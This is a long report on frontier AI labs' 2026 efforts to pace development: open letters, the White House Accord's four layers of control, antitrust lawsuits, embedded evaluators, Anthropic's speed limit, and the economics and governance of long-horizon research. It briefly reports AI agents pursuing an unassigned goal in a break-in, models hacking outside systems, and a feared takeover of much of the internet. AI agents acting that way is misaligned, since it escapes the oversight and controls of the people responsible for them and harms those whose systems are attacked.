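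On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* (2026). They wanted Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools were meant to be ready in case a slowdown ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

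The signatories of an open letter by frontier lab employees cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason that no lab could slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The letter was evidence that many people inside the labs would welcome a slowdown, which matters when each lab doubts the others' willingness, but it gave nobody a way to check whether the other labs were willing.

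By September the warnings were more urgent. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra days before that report.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then proposed a plan and gave two reasons for acting now. AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

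Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can, so he now believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
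3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. The other steps were proposals, and only the limits on speed would directly change what a lab gains by racing.

Trent (2026) recounts in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed within hours. Three days after the essay appeared, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

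In September, Amodei wrote that AI systems building their successors "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". But according to Mowshowitz, the S-1 that Anthropic filed for its share offering the next month put such systems at the core of its business plan. The two documents can be consistent if Anthropic would give up that plan only when its rivals did too. Anthropic set the same condition for supporting a pause.

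### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics suspected that the companies wanted protection from competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believed that Amodei's concern was genuine but argued that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and already did much of the testing it wanted governments to require. Karpf also noted that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone Anthropic's public offering.

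This objection is stronger for some rules than for others. Testing and audits cost a large company roughly as much as a small one. If they cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.03% of its revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would pay 20%. A limit on how fast the most capable models improve would instead restrict the leaders and let followers catch up. But a limit that applied equally to every lab would preserve the current ranking, and the leaders would keep their customers while spending less on training.

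Who writes the rule and whom it binds matter more than Amodei's motive, because a company can sincerely worry about a danger and still prefer the version of the rule that burdens it least.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" was Trump's new name for AI in general.) Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed for the companies, Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

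| Layer | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff running the controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and stop them from entering other systems in unintended ways |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all the others and make sure that problems are fixed |

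The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements or penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Trump called it "morally binding" and wanted the companies to police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

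If the companies follow the accord, their own directors will see more of what they do. Rivals would learn little, because the auditors report to the board of the company they audit. The accord also doesn't reduce the reward for arriving first. It requires no extra research, and in Gan's model, even a fivefold increase in mandatory safety research left the risk of catastrophe above 50% when capability research was unrestricted.

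Internal checks also depend on executives heeding warnings. On the day of the accord's signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, such warnings should reach an independent committee of the board, which would be an improvement if the committee were willing to delay a release.

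### Why competition law gets in the way

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab may slow down on its own for any reason. But if several labs agree to improve their products more slowly, they may be breaking the law, because customers lose the better products that competition would have brought.

Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In the 1970s a society of professional engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the law assumes that competition is good for the public and leaves exceptions to Congress. Agreements that don't concern prices can also be challenged. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution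 controls, and they settled without admitting guilt. The AI labs want to hold back something dangerous rather than something protective, but they would also be agreeing not to compete on research.

Amodei wrote in September that the labs would need a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX unit that includes xAI, in a federal court in California (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, and they want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of a class of customers. If a court found, for example, that 50 million subscribers had each lost $20, the companies would owe $3 billion after tripling.

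The plaintiffs rely on the executives' own statements and press reports to argue that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait as a sign of intent. The companies could answer that several executives may endorse the same idea without agreeing to do anything.

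Labs can't trust each other to slow down voluntarily unless they say what they will do and respond to what others say. The plaintiffs in the suit are using those exchanges as evidence, so a lab's lawyers now have a reason to advise silence, whatever the court decides. The suit probably did more than any other event of 2026 to make it harder for labs to hold back.

Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but Congress had not enacted one by the time of the suit. Law360 reported that the companies later asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the administration called "moat-digging", according to the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.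 Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

AI firms may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do. Miller, a lawyer, found in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Firms can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and under a 1984 law, partners in a registered research venture risk paying only actual rather than triple damages. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

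The law is therefore fairly lenient toward labs that share the cost of safety research, which would reduce the spillover problem because everyone who benefits could help pay. It is much stricter about agreements to slow capability research, which are the ones that would change a lab's incentive to race.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei's promise about evaluators produced the most concrete result. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR had access similar to an employee's and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

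OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four organisations that test or study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These arrangements make labs' conduct visible, which Fudenberg and Koh consider essential for lasting restraint. Under Amodei's plan, the evaluators check whether a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. They could notice if a lab skipped tests or used a powerful model internally for months before announcing it.

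How much rivals learn depends on what the evaluators publish and when. A lab will treat its next model's capabilities as confidential, but a rival would need to know them to tell whether the lab was pacing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, pacing breaks down if a firm can hide its progress for more than about eight months, so a report that appeared after that would be too late to keep the other lab pacing.

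It is also difficult to keep evaluators independent. Karpf argued that bank examiners are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, but if the industry pays them as well as its engineers, they will depend on it for their income. He compared the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

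Evaluators also rely on what employees tell them. An OpenAI researcher who believed Korbak's disputed account of his dismissal might hesitate to volunteer bad news to METR.

### Anthropic's speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly a lab could use its newest AI to build the next one. Amodei still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

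Anthropic immediately adopted a small version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The company may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The pledge covers only capability research, so the safety team can use each such model two weeks before capability researchers can. This modestly changes how the lab divides its resources.

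The mathematician Olle Häggström thought Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days with each new generation of Claude was hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He supposed that six more generations might be enough to reach the most dangerous capabilities, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks. Amodei proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Six waits of that length would add up to between 12 and 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei had said would greatly reduce the risk. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, since researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

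Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. That is a significant concession in an industry where DeepSeek once matched an OpenAI model within four months. But Anthropic may have sacrificed less than it seems, because chips were scarce and it could use the freed ones to serve paying customers. Investors didn't seem alarmed, and Parekh reported that the shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

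The new measures don't depend on what other labs do, unlike the promise in Anthropic's scaling policy. They give rivals a reason to slow down only through what Amodei calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he wrote, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

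This is a plausible way for one lab to change another's incentives, since labs compete fiercely for researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but suspected that some recruits name the practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. His larger objection was that by staying at the front to set an example on safety, Anthropic also gives its rivals a reason to build more capable models sooner.

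## Do shareholders make companies cut slow research?

Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced that it would delay its next training run, which is some evidence against the old claim that shareholders care only about the next quarter. Economists have tested that claim for decades, but nearly all of their evidence comes from other industries, because the independent AI labs had no public shareholders before 2026.

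### Why managers cut research that investors want

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that a manager who cares about the share price may cut research that is worth more than it costs, even if investors are rational and expect the cut. Many economists had thought that such a manager would keep this research because investors want the company to keep it.

Suppose a manager owns 1% of a company and will sell a tenth of those shares this year. The company pays out its profit as dividends, and its discount rate is 10%. By quietly dropping a project, the manager can add $1 million to this year's profit, at a cost of $1.3 million next year. In today's money that cost is $1.18 million, so the company should keep the project. The manager's own sums come out differently:

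1. The extra profit adds $10,000 to the manager's dividend.
2. Investors see the higher profit but not the cut. They know from experience that about a fifth of any change in profit lasts, so they expect an extra $200,000 every year. At a 10% rate that is worth $2 million, and the manager's shares sell for $2,000 more.
3. Next year's loss costs the manager $10,636 in today's money, because they still own nine-tenths of their shares.

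The manager comes out $1,364 ahead and drops the project.

Investors can work this out, so they look at the reported profit and subtract the boost they expect cuts to have given it. On average, they pay the right price, but the manager still can't stop cutting. Suppose investors expect the usual cuts to have added $10 million. If the manager makes none, profit comes in $10 million short, investors assume a fifth of the shortfall is permanent, and the company's market value drops by $20 million. Stein compared this to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers made no cuts and investors expected none, but then any manager could gain by making cuts.

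In Stein's model, managers keep cutting until the last dollar they add to this year's profit costs the company, next year,

(1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + π × α / r)

Here r is the discount rate, π is the fraction of their shares that managers sell, and α is the fraction of a change in profit that investors expect to last. In the example this comes to $1.47, so managers turn down any project that returns less than 47% a year. With a 10% discount rate, the formula gives these minimum returns:

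| Shares the manager sells | Investors expect 5% of a change to last | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 19% | 27% | 45% |
| 10% | 28% | 47% | 83% |

Few real companies demand returns as high as the highest of these, and the direction of the effect matters more than its size. The effect can also arise when a manager doesn't sell shares, because the fraction π can also stand for the chance of a takeover or the company's need to raise money by issuing new shares. Several AI labs have a great need to do this.

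Stein's result depends on investors not seeing the cut. They can see a new factory, and accounting rules make companies report their total research spending. Stein's examples of hidden investment are better customer service and low prices meant to win market share. Investors can easily see an AI lab's data centres, but not how the lab divides its chips and its researchers' time. If a lab moved chips from a safety experiment to paying customers, its revenue would rise, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the increase came from the move or from growing demand.

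Young companies should feel less of this pressure, because this year's profit reveals little about their future. A fund manager told Stein that analysts joked about high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." By that logic, AI labs will come under more pressure as they start to make money. But Stein's reasoning also applies to any other number investors watch. If they judge a lab by its revenue growth or its test scores, the lab has a reason to put those ahead of work that improves neither.

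### What companies do near a profit target

In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked financial executives at 401 companies what they might do if they were about to miss a quarterly profit target. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if that meant a small loss of value. Only 8% said they would change their accounting assumptions. Asked a separate question, 78% said they would give up some value to make profits smoother.

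The executives' reasons sound a lot like Stein's model. They say investors assume that any healthy company can find another cent or two of earnings per share when it has to, so investors read a narrow miss as a sign of hidden trouble. One finance chief compared a missed earnings target to a cockroach, because people who see one assume there are hundreds behind the walls.

Only about a tenth of the executives whom Graham and colleagues approached took part, and the question was hypothetical. It also grouped research with advertising and maintenance, so some of the 80% might not cut research. The answers from private companies are a bigger problem for the view that the stock market is to blame. Among private companies, 86% said they would cut discretionary spending and 59% said they would delay a project, slightly more than among listed companies. There were fewer than 50 private companies,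 so the difference may be chance, but they were not much more patient than listed ones. Their executives worried more about breaking the terms of their loans, which suggests that lenders can also push companies to favour short-term results.

Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, compared the behavior of companies that just met stock analysts' profit forecasts with that of companies that just missed them. The data covered about 1,500 listed American companies between 1990 and 2018.

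| Outcome | Companies that just met the forecast, compared with those that just missed |
|---|---|
| Growth in research spending | 4.4 percentage points lower |
| Growth in capital spending | 2.0 points lower, which could be chance |
| Growth in patents over the next four years | 23 points lower |
| Top executives' pay | 3.6% higher |
| Share returns around the announcement | 4.4 points higher |

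Terry doesn't treat these gaps as the effect of meeting a forecast. If ten companies are about to narrowly miss their forecasts and four cut research to avoid it, those four end up just above their forecasts. The gap shows that some companies are cutting research to meet forecasts, but it doesn't measure how much research the whole economy loses.

Accounting rules help explain why companies cut research more than buildings and machines. American companies must subtract research spending from profit at once, but they spread the cost of equipment over the years they use it. If a lab buys $1 billion of chips and writes them off over five years, its first-year profit falls by $200 million, whereas spending $1 billion on researchers' pay reduces profit by the full $1 billion. This favours work that needs many chips over work that needs many people, and safety research usually needs fewer chips.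 The bias is smaller at labs that rent their computing power, because rent also comes off profit immediately.

Stein described how Analog Devices, a chipmaker, may have responded to a change in an accounting rule. In 1980 it set up a subsidiary to invest in small technology firms, whose losses did not appear in its own profits. In 1985 a new accounting standard required it to report those losses. Its investments in the firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research kept growing. This is only one company, and it may have run out of good firms to back.

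### After a company lists its shares

Companies often go public just after a breakthrough, so their research would probably look worse in the following years even if shareholders had no influence. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, avoided this problem by studying companies that had filed to go public. Some went public and others withdrew and stayed private, often because the Nasdaq stock index fell in the two months after they filed. A short dip in the market has little to do with the quality of one company's research, so Bernstein could use it to separate the effect of going public from the reasons for doing so.

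The study covered nearly 2,000 companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003. Over the next five years, going public cut the novelty of a company's patents by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited them. The number of patents didn't change. Newly listed companies also bought other firms, which supplied almost a third of their patents.

Andrews (2013), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that inventors were about 18% more likely to leave a company that went public, and that the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. The fall in innovation was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had more protection from investors. That points to market pressure, but inventors also have their own reasons to leave. Many suddenly become rich, and their share of any later discovery is smaller.

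Companies may also go public because they are ready to sell what they have invented. Larrain, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Going Public on Firm Profitability and Commercialization Strategy*, compared completed and withdrawn offerings in 16 European countries. They found that profitability and sales per employee rose after listing, and that the companies expanded into more countries. A company that expands this way may well do less adventurous research without reducing its long-run value to its owners.

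Anthropic went public too recently for anyone to see such an effect there. If Bernstein's pattern appears, it may not show up in the research budget, since the companies he studied filed as many patents after going public as before. Researchers leaving would be the earlier sign, and this could especially hurt safety research because so few people know the field well.

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries between 2001 and 2011. The private companies invested substantially more on average, and their investment responded about four times as strongly to changes in opportunities. Where share prices didn't react to news about profits, listed and private companies responded equally. The more share prices reacted, the less listed companies responded. Stein's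 model predicts this pattern, because managers in the model gain less from cutting investment when investors pay little attention to this year's profit.

Much of this may not carry over to AI labs. The study measured investment in general rather than research, and most private companies in America have a few owners who run the business and can't easily sell. A venture-backed lab has investors who plan to sell within years, so OpenAI may be closer to a listed company in this respect than to a family firm.

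### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) describes a way to study research that companies never carried out. A company that wants to sell a cancer drug usually has to prove that the drug helps patients live longer. That takes a few years with very sick patients and can take decades with healthier ones. In one pair of prostate cancer studies, a private company funded the 3-year trial for advanced disease, while the US government funded the 18-year trial for early disease.

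Among all trials between 1973 and 2011, the economists counted nearly 12,000 open to patients whose cancer had spread, about 10% of whom survive for five years. Just over 6,000 were open to patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survive that long. Fewer than 500 trials tested ways to prevent cancer.

Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers attract less research because they are harder to treat or offer fewer good ideas, by looking at cancers for which regulators accept a quicker measure than survival. For leukaemia, for example, companies can use blood cell counts, as the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) explains. Among those cancers, the ones whose patients live longer did not attract less research. Long trials also deterred private funders more than public ones, which suggests that companies weigh delay more heavily than society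 would. Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the long waits.

However, the study can't show that shareholders caused the gap, because Budish and colleagues could not tell how much of it came from impatience and how much from patents. An American patent lasts 20 years, and companies usually file for one before trials begin. A drug with a 3-year trial might have 17 years of protected sales, while one with an 18-year trial would have two, so even a patient company would prefer the first drug.

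Quick measures, such as blood counts, are the most useful part of the study for AI. Long-horizon safety research has no equivalent, which makes it hard to fund in stages. But a bad measure would be worse than none, because labs would optimize for it and trust methods that don't work.

### If shareholders are so impatient, where is the damage?

Kaplan (2017), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, pointed out that critics had been accusing American companies of short-term thinking since about 1980. If companies had neglected the future for 35 years, the harm should have been visible by the time he wrote. Instead, corporate profits were close to their highest share of the economy since the early 1950s.

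Kaplan also looked at venture capital funds, which can wait ten years or more for their money. If listed companies were dropping good long-term projects, these funds should have earned spectacular returns by picking them up. They did very well in the 1990s, but funds that started between 1999 and 2002 did worse than the stock market, and those from the next six years beat it only slightly. Mark Roe, a law professor whom Kaplan cites, had argued in 2013 that the whole economy matters more than the stock market, since private investors can take on projects that listed companies won't.

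Investors also pay high prices for distant profits. American shares cost 28.7 times their average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years when Kaplan wrote, compared with a historical median of 16.1. By the standard formula, the price of a share divided by its earnings is

1 / (R − g)

where R is the return that investors require and g is the growth they expect. The rise in prices implies that R − g fell from 6.2% to 3.5%. If companies were starving their own future, g should have fallen, which would push prices down.

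Kaplan partly concedes that lower real interest rates could explain the higher share prices. Those rates may have fallen by about three percentage points since the early 1980s, which would be enough on its own to explain the increase. He replies that share prices have historically tended to be low when real interest rates were very low. High profits are ambiguous evidence too, because a company with little competition can earn them without investing much. And like a listed company, a venture fund that must repay its investors within about 13 years can't wait for an 18-year drug trial.

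The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Terry estimated that pressure to meet profit targets lowers American growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, which after 35 years would leave the economy about 2% smaller than it would otherwise be. That is a lot of money, but the effect would not be visible in Kaplan's charts.

Companies also cut some research that isn't worth funding. Managers may keep a large, prestigious laboratory because they enjoy running it, even when it isn't worth the money to shareholders. In Terry's model, boards accept short-term targets because the targets restrain such managers, which makes companies about 1% more valuable. Technology companies may also have good reason to plan less far ahead. Marginal Revolution's *Is corporate thinking too short-term?* (2016) points out that the average corporate asset in information technology lasts about six years, compared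 with 12 to 15 in consumer products.

Prestige could be a serious problem at AI labs, because their leaders may want to be the first to build superintelligence regardless of the effect on shareholders. Owners who insisted on early profits would then hold back both the race and slow research. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, impatient owners favour racing because its extra profits come early. But in practice a lab has to buy chips before it earns those profits, so impatient owners might refuse to pay for the race at all.

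### What AI investors have been willing to wait for

So far, shareholders have funded AI firms' spending. Axios put OpenAI's long-term commitments in February 2026 at more than $1.4 trillion, many times its yearly revenue. Anthropic's first public shareholders valued it at $1.5 trillion, although it had an operating loss in the first nine months of the year. If those shareholders want a return of 10% a year and get no dividends for five years, Anthropic would have to be worth about $2.4 trillion in 2031. If it were then valued at 25 times its yearly profit, that profit would have to be almost $100 billion.

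Shareholders of larger companies have been choosier. On 29 October 2025, Alphabet and Meta both raised their forecasts for capital spending, most of it on AI. Alphabet's shares rose by about 3% the next day and Meta's fell by 11%. Alphabet rents computing power to other companies and had a long list of orders, whereas Meta mostly uses its data centres itself. Meta also reported a tax charge of almost $16 billion the same evening as its forecast, which probably contributed to the fall. Three months later, Meta forecast spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, far more than the year before, and its shares rose by about 10% because it also expected revenue to grow quickly.

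Investors seem to have reacted more to evidence of a return than to the spending itself. In October 2022, Meta planned to spend more, much of it on virtual reality, while its revenue was shrinking, and its shares fell by about a quarter in one day. Two weeks later it cut 11,000 jobs, although its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes and other shareholders couldn't have forced him to.

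A rise in the share price doesn't prove that a company is investing enough. Stein noted that if managers approve only projects with very high returns, investors should welcome every project they hear about, even when managers are turning down many other good ones.

Chinese investors have also backed companies that lose money on research. Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu, spent about seven times its revenue on research and development in 2024 and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Shares in its rival MiniMax, which listed a day later, roughly doubled on their first day. When Alibaba announced in September 2025 that it would spend more on AI than the 380 billion yuan it had already promised, its Hong Kong shares rose about 9%.

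These investors are patient, but long-horizon research requires a different kind of patience. A data centre can start earning money within a year or two, and its chips wear out or become obsolete within about six. Shareholders can use quarterly revenue figures to check whether the plan is working, but they can't do that with a ten-year research project.

It is harder to tell whether investors would wait as long for results from safety research. Alphabet announces its capital spending every quarter, but no large AI company announces a safety research budget, so researchers can't study how share prices react to one. The closest substitute is the rise in Anthropic's shares after it delayed its training run. Investors may have approved of the caution, expected the company to sell the spare computing power, or had feared a longer delay.

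Private investors will pay for some research that safety teams care about. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, raised about $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. But Goodfire can sell its tools to companies that want their models to work better, and it raised far less than the $3 billion that investors gave Safe Superintelligence to build a superintelligence.

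### Patient owners can still refuse to pay

Shareholders who are willing to wait ten years for a return may still not pay for benefits that go to other people. At a 10% discount rate, the earlier $60 million project, with an average payoff of $200 million after ten years, breaks even only if the company keeps 78% of that payoff. With perfectly patient owners, whose discount rate is zero, the company would need to keep only 30%. But if the project is safety research and 95% of the benefit goes to the public and to rivals, the company can expect to collect $10 million, which is a $50 million loss even for perfectly patient owners.

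Shareholders' impatience and their narrow focus on their own returns can both lead companies to drop slow research. Patient shareholders who care only about returns would still fund the search for a new way for machines to learn, because it could make them very rich, but impatient ones would cut it. Investors have put billions of dollars into labs with no products, and shareholders have accepted years of losses in pursuit of more capable models, which looks more like a narrow focus on returns than impatience. Meta's job cuts at its basic-research lab are evidence of impatience, though Meta may also have doubted that it would keep the returns from that research.

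In Terry's model, short-term targets benefit shareholders but leave the public about 1% worse off, because the targets discourage some research that would have helped other companies and customers. The shareholders in the model aren't making a mistake that better information could correct.

Longer lock-ups or bonuses that depend on results ten years later can make a company more patient, but they don't give it a larger share of the benefit from preventing a catastrophe. Public funding, or having all the labs share the cost, would address that problem more directly.

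### Shareholders who own a little of everything

Many people hold shares through index funds, which own a small part of almost every listed company, so a disaster that wiped out the economy would destroy all their investments.

The earlier $200 million project, which lowers the chance of such a disaster by 0.01 percentage points, is worth $150 million to people who own only Anthropic, less than it costs. If all listed American companies together are worth $70 trillion, the project is worth $7 billion to people who own the whole market. A fund with 5% of every company, including Anthropic, would bear $10 million of the cost and gain $350 million.

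Diversified investors can also tolerate research that will probably fail, because one failure barely affects them. In an early draft of his study, Bernstein (2011) gave this as a reason to expect going public to help innovation. A lab's managers have their careers and much of their wealth in one company, so they have more to fear from a failed project.

Index funds nevertheless have little reason to press a lab for more safety research. The $350 million belongs to the fund's customers. If the fund charges them 0.05% a year, its managers earn an extra $175,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for many experts on AI safety. A rival fund that did nothing would gain just as much for its own customers. Pressing the lab would also work only if the fund's votes could affect the outcome and the lab's directors were free to consider the fund's other holdings when setting the budget.

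Owning shares across the whole market doesn't make an investor want AI to slow down either. Some of an AI lab's earnings come at the expense of other companies the investor owns. Axios described Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, as "melting down software stocks", and a fund that owns those stocks as well as Anthropic gains less from the tool than Anthropic does. But the fund also gains if AI makes most companies more productive. Suppose AI will add a fifth to the value of the whole market, or $14 trillion. At a 10% discount rate, a one-year delay costs shareholders about $1.3 trillion, so it has to lower the risk of disaster by roughly 1.5 percentage points to be worthwhile for them. The $200 million research project needs to lower that risk by only about 0.0003 points. Diversified shareholders therefore have a much stronger financial case for safety research than for slowing down.

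## Can ownership and governance rules protect slow research?

Shareholders who dislike how a company spends its money can sell their shares, vote against its directors or sue them. American law makes such lawsuits hard to win, and founders or a nonprofit hold enough power at the biggest AI companies to withstand most shareholder votes. Shareholders can still sell, and the companies also face several pressures that don't come from shareholders.

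### How much freedom directors have

Anthropic and OpenAI, like most large American companies, are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means not putting their own interests first. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors have met both duties. A shareholder who sues over a research project they consider a waste of money will normally lose unless the directors had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or barely considered the decision.

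The most famous case against a generous company is *Dodge v. Ford*, decided in Michigan in 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends and said openly that he wanted to use the money to employ more people and sell cheaper cars. The court made the company pay out about $19 million but refused to stop Ford's new factory, saying that judges "are not business experts". In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the founders of Craigslist, who had openly put its community culture ahead of its value to shareholders.

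Directors get into legal trouble mainly when they admit that spending won't benefit shareholders, and a lab rarely has to admit that about safety research. It can point to customers' trust, future regulation or the cost of an accident. Delaware courts also let directors wait a long time for results. In 1989 they allowed the directors of Time Inc. to reject an offer of $200 a share because it would have disrupted a long-term plan to merge with Warner. The main exception is a sale of the whole company for cash, when directors must seek the best price. An ordinary company couldn't then accept a lower bid in return for a promise to keep the safety team.

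A lab that blames its legal duties for cutting slow research therefore has a weak excuse.

### What a public benefit corporation adds

Delaware's statute requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance its public purpose against shareholders' returns, but doesn't specify how much weight to give each. A decision is lawful if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and chose something that a person of sound judgment could approve. Directors could probably meet this standard whether their lab gave 1% or 50% of its chips to safety research.

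Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. At a listed company, they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,000 shares would be enough, so a few worried investors could bring a case. They would probably lose, because the standard is lenient. Members of the public can sue the company if its product injures them, but not for neglecting its mission.

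Benefit corporation status helps most where ordinary corporate law is strictest. Directors can openly fund something that will never make a profit, and in a sale they can probably consider more than the price. But a company can give up the status, and since 2020 Delaware's default rule has required only a majority of the votes to do so. CNBC later reported that Musk's xAI, which started in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, had dropped the status by May 2024.

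### Anthropic's five kinds of shares

Anthropic separates the right to profits from the right to vote:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
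| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic warned buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The one exception is when most of the founders can't agree on how to use their share. Its votes then follow the split among Class A holders, so public investors could decide the question. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their company for 90 days.

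Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If Anthropic spent an extra $1 billion on research that never earned anything, the founders would bear about $100 million of the loss today, or about $20 million after keeping their pledges. They would have 50.1% of the votes in either case. Bearing so little of the cost makes it easier for them to fund research that mostly benefits outsiders, but also to overspend on a race that they want to win for its own sake.

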